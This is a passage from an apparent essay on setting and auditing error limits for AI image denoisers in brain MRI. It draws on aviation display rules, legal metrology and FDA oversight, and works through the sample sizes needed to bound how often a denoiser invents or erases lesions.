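Neighbouring pixels in a denoised image also share errors, because the network blends them. Suppose each pixel is off by about 10 units and someone averages 100 of them to measure a lesion's brightness. The average is off by about 1 unit if the errors are independent, but by 10 if all the pixels share the same error. Assuming independent errors in a denoised image could therefore understate the uncertainty of this average by up to a factor of ten.

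JCGM's approach to uncertainty assumes that nobody made a mistake in the measurement, so it doesn't cover an invented lesion. For example, a radiologist could carefully measure a lesion that doesn't exist and report its diameter as 6 ± 1 mm.

Metrologists class the presence or absence of a lesion, like blood group or species, as a nominal property, meaning one that has no magnitude. Under the current edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, measurement doesn't apply to nominal properties. Bilson and colleagues at the UK's National Physical Laboratory propose stating a probability for each possible answer, just as an uncertainty describes the spread of a quantity. The VIM's fourth edition may fill this gap. Its draft, which was open for voting from April to July 2026, has a new chapter on nominal properties with its own terms for uncertainty, calibration and traceability.

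A fidelity requirement needs a limit on the uncertainty in sizes and brightness, and a separate limit on how often the processing adds or removes something.

### Cockpits, water meters and medical software

Aviation regulators already limit how often a display may mislead people. In FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), its guidance on cockpit displays, the US Federal Aviation Administration lists examples of display failures with a severity and an acceptable likelihood for each. (Attitude is the angle of the aircraft's nose and wings to the horizon.)

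| Failure | Severity | Acceptable likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Both primary displays show a misleading attitude | Catastrophic | Extremely improbable |
| One primary display shows a misleading attitude | Hazardous | Extremely remote |
| All primary attitude displays go blank | Major to hazardous | Remote to extremely remote |
| A required engine reading is misleading on more than one engine | Catastrophic | Extremely improbable |
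| Required engine readings are missing on more than one engine | Hazardous | Extremely remote |
| The weather radar picture is misleading | Major | Remote |

The agency's general guidance on system safety gives rough numbers for these terms. "Remote" means at most about one failure in 100,000 flight hours, "extremely remote" one in 10 million, and "extremely improbable" one in a billion.

The FAA rates a misleading primary attitude display as more serious than a blank one. Pilots who see a blank screen know to use the standby instrument, but they may trust a plausible false horizon. If one primary display and the standby are both wrong, the FAA treats the failure as catastrophic, partly because the crew may not be able to tell which display is correct. It also rates an engine indicator that shows too much thrust during take-off as catastrophic, because the error can lead directly to a crash,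 and it has kept that rating through repeated debates.

The ratings are examples, and the guidance is not legally binding, as a draft update to the FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* makes clear. A manufacturer may show in another way that its design is safe. The guidance also covers enhanced vision systems, which show pilots a sensor's picture of the view ahead. A learned sharpening step in such a system would presumably count as part of the display, so a false runway edge that it added could be a misleading display.

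Legal metrology, the law on measurements used in trade, sets numerical error limits that can vary with operating conditions. For example, the EU's Measuring Instruments Directive allows a cold-water meter an error of 2% over most of its flow range and 5% at the lowest flows. It also requires the software that affects the measurement to be identifiable and secured, and tampering to leave evidence.

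The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) describes two ways to update an instrument in its guidance on instrument software. After a "verified" update, someone has to check the instrument again before anyone uses it. In a "traced" update, the instrument confirms that the new software is authentic and intact, installs it and logs the change. A traced update works if an authority has already approved the new software. For a learned model, approval would have to include new tests on scans, because reviewers can't tell what the network will do by reading its code.

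FDA controls medical software mainly by reviewing it before sale. To sell a learned reconstruction product, a manufacturer usually has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA has no general numerical limit on invented or erased lesions. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, but FDA can approve changes in advance if the manufacturer submits a plan describing them, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks.

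*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) concludes that FDA now treats managing hallucinations as an obligation throughout a product's life, citing the agency's December 2024 final guidance on predetermined change control plans and its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. That may overstate what the plans achieve, because a plan only commits a manufacturer to the tests in it. If those tests measured only average image quality, an updated model could pass and still add false lesions to images. The sFRC test could help, but Kc and colleagues, who developed it at FDA, state that their article doesn't represent the agency's policy.

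### A requirement for one MRI denoiser

Suppose that a hospital wants to buy a network that removes noise from fourfold accelerated brain scans. Its radiologists will use the scans to look for tumours that have spread to the brain, after an injection that makes such tumours appear bright. The requirement could look like this, with limits that the hospital's own doctors would need to review:

| Item | Requirement |
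|---|---|
| Intended use | Finding tumours of 3 mm or more in adults, and measuring the longest diameter of those of 5 mm or more |
| Standard of comparison | A complete scan of the same person in the same session |
| Permitted transformations | Reducing noise only. The output must reproduce the scanner's samples to within the noise, and must not have more pixels than the input. |
| Error limits | Fewer than 1 invented lesion per 1,000 scans and fewer than 2 erased lesions per 100, each with 95% confidence. Bias in diameter of at most 0.5 mm, and a 95% range no wider than ±1.5 mm. |
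| Operating range | The scanner models, receiver coils, settings and noise levels in the test, and patients who have had no brain surgery |
| Outside that range | Show the conventional reconstruction, with the reason |
| Record | The raw samples, both images, the software version and the settings, for as long as the hospital keeps the scan |
| Notice to the viewer | A label on every denoised image with the software version and the smallest lesion size tested, and a key that switches to the conventional image |
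| Updates | Repeat the full test before using any version that changes the output, and after any scanner update that affects the samples |

The comparison with a complete scan is mainly a decision standard, because it tests whether radiologists find the same tumours. Data consistency is a signal standard, and the diameter limits are a scene standard. Each catches errors that the other two might miss. For example, an invented 3 mm spot might agree with the samples, and a tumour that radiologists still find might appear 2 mm too small.

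A complete scan also contains noise, so it is an imperfect reference. Two radiologists should therefore read the denoised image and the complete scan separately, then compare the images side by side wherever their readings differ. A lesion counts as invented only if both agree that it is missing from the complete scan.

The hospital needs a separate set of patients to test the limit on erased lesions. If the network erases none of 149 real tumours, the hospital can be 95% confident that it erases fewer than 2 in 100. Most of the 3,000 or so scans in the test for invented lesions should come from people without tumours, because an invented lesion is most harmful in a healthy brain.

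Falling back on the conventional image follows the same logic as the cockpit ratings. A radiologist can see that detail is missing from a noisy image, but not from a clean, false one. The scanner can check its own model, coil and settings, and it can estimate the noise. It can't reliably detect past brain surgery, so a radiographer has to enter that. The fallback also doesn't help when a patient is unusual in a way that nobody thought to list.

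The switch to the conventional image follows Kachelrieß's advice to compare with non-AI images when in doubt. One of his tests shows why the comparison should be available for every part of a scan. He used software to divide a chest CT scan into 15,547 segments, then compared both the noisy low-dose image and the network's cleaned version with a high-dose image. The network made about 530 segments (3.4%) worse. The test covered only one patient and doesn't show how many of the changes mattered medically.

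### How many scans the test needs

Suppose a network invents a lesion in a share p of scans, and the scans are independent of one another. The chance of finding no invented lesions in n scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show with 95% confidence that a system invents lesions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scans, an auditor needs to test about 3,000 scans and find no invented lesions. The usual shortcut for this number is to divide 3 by the maximum allowed rate. If the auditor finds one invented lesion, supporting the same claim takes about 4,750 scans, and if the auditor finds two, it takes about 6,300.

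A good network can fail this test by bad luck. A network that adds a false lesion to 1 scan in 5,000, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 scans without an error. If the auditor uses 6,300 scans and allows two errors, that chance of passing rises to 87%, with the same protection against a bad network. The auditor has to choose the number of scans and allowed errors in advance, because the 95% confidence would no longer hold if a manufacturer could keep adding scans after each failure until it passed.

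The result covers only the mix of patients and scanners in the test. If 150 of the 3,000 scans come from one scanner model and none has an invented lesion, the hospital can only be confident that the rate of invented lesions on that model is below about 2%. It should therefore choose the mix to match its own patients, or test the scanner models it uses most.

If two radiologists each read two images from each of 3,000 patients, they make 12,000 readings. At five minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or about half a working year for one person. The audit might not need extra scanner time, because an auditor can take complete scans that hospitals have already stored, remove three quarters of the samples and run the denoiser on the rest. Part of the test should still use real accelerated scans, which can differ from simulated ones, for example because the patient has less time to move.

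Stored samples make later updates much less work to test, because the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same samples and have radiologists read only the scans where the two outputs differ noticeably. However, if the manufacturer can see the test scans, it can tune the network to them, so the auditor should keep them secret and regularly replace some. Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If ten successive versions each invented exactly 1 lesion per 1,000 scans, and the auditor tested each on 3,000 new scans, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass.

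### Who could run the audit

The manufacturer knows the most about its network but has the strongest reason to want it to pass. A regulator can demand documents but may not have enough staff to read thousands of scans. A hospital physicist can test the exact scanner that patients will use, but a single hospital may take years to collect enough cases. The best arrangement is probably an independent laboratory that several hospitals pay jointly, with a regulator that can check its work. The laboratory should publish failures as well as passes, since hospitals could otherwise see only the versions that did well.

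What an auditor can find out depends on the access it gets:

| Access | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Finished images only | Whether they look plausible, and whether a later complete scan confirms a lesion |
| The conventional image from the same samples | Whether a doubtful lesion depends on the network |
| The ability to run each version on samples of the auditor's choice | The rates of invented and erased lesions, the errors in diameter, behaviour outside the operating range, and the effect of updates |
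| The forward model, including coil data and the sampling pattern | Whether the output agrees with the samples, and which details the scanner could not have recorded |
| A description of the training data and a log of versions | Which patients the network rarely saw in training, and when an error first appeared |

Most of the requirement depends on the auditor being able to run each version on chosen samples. The manufacturer could allow this on a locked computer without revealing the network's parameters, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse. The auditor also needs to keep the samples hidden from the manufacturer and confirm that the version tested is the one on the hospital's scanners. A hash of the software would be enough to confirm the version.

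The forward model may be harder to obtain. Kc and colleagues note that even developers may lack the system matrix, which is the forward model in numerical form, or full details of how a scanner collected its data. The scanner and the denoiser may also come from different companies, so a hospital has to negotiate access to this information before it buys the scanner.

### One form, different limits

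A brain scanner, a hearing aid and a phone need different limits, but the nine items in the table could apply to all three. The VIM has a term, target measurement uncertainty, for an upper limit that people choose according to how they will use the result. A kitchen scale and a pharmacy balance, for example, can share the definition of a gram while having very different limits. For a hearing aid, the standard of comparison might be the words that a listener with normal hearing would pick out in a quiet room, and the error limit might cover changed negations and numbers.

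Phones are a harder case because people use them for nearly everything, and a manufacturer could escape any limit by declaring that its zoom is only for fun. The FDA can infer a medical device's intended use from its labels and advertising as well as from the manufacturer's statements, and a consumer regulator could do the same for cameras. A company that advertises its zoom for capturing the details of a historic building would then have to state how often those details are wrong. The regulator could also require a phone that detects text to leave it blurred when the sensor data don't determine the letters.

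The other objection is that rare failures take too much work to measure, but a thousand hours of reading seems reasonable to find out whether a network invents a lesion in 1 scan in 1,000. At that rate, a group of hospitals that did 150,000 of these scans a year could have up to 150 patients with an invented lesion annually, and some of them would have further scans or even surgery.

The objection is much stronger for rarer errors. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 scans and 100,000 hours of reading. Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale, since testing a limit of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of flying. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts, and they install independent displays so that several things have to go wrong at once.

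A hospital can partly copy this by having radiologists check every new lesion against the conventional image. If the network adds a false lesion to 1 scan in 1,000, and the conventional image seems to confirm 1 in 100 of those, then 1 scan in 100,000 would have a false lesion in both. But the 1 in 100 figure has to be measured, because both images are made from the same samples and a disturbance in those samples can produce the same false lesion in both.

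Monitoring after sale can measure error rates that are too low for testing before sale to measure. If the group of hospitals also took a complete scan of every fiftieth patient, it would collect 3,000 comparisons a year, and each of those patients would need a few extra minutes. After several years it would have evidence about error rates well below 1 in 1,000, provided that the network hadn't changed. Each update would restart the count, so a hospital that wants to know about rare errors has a good reason to refuse small improvements.
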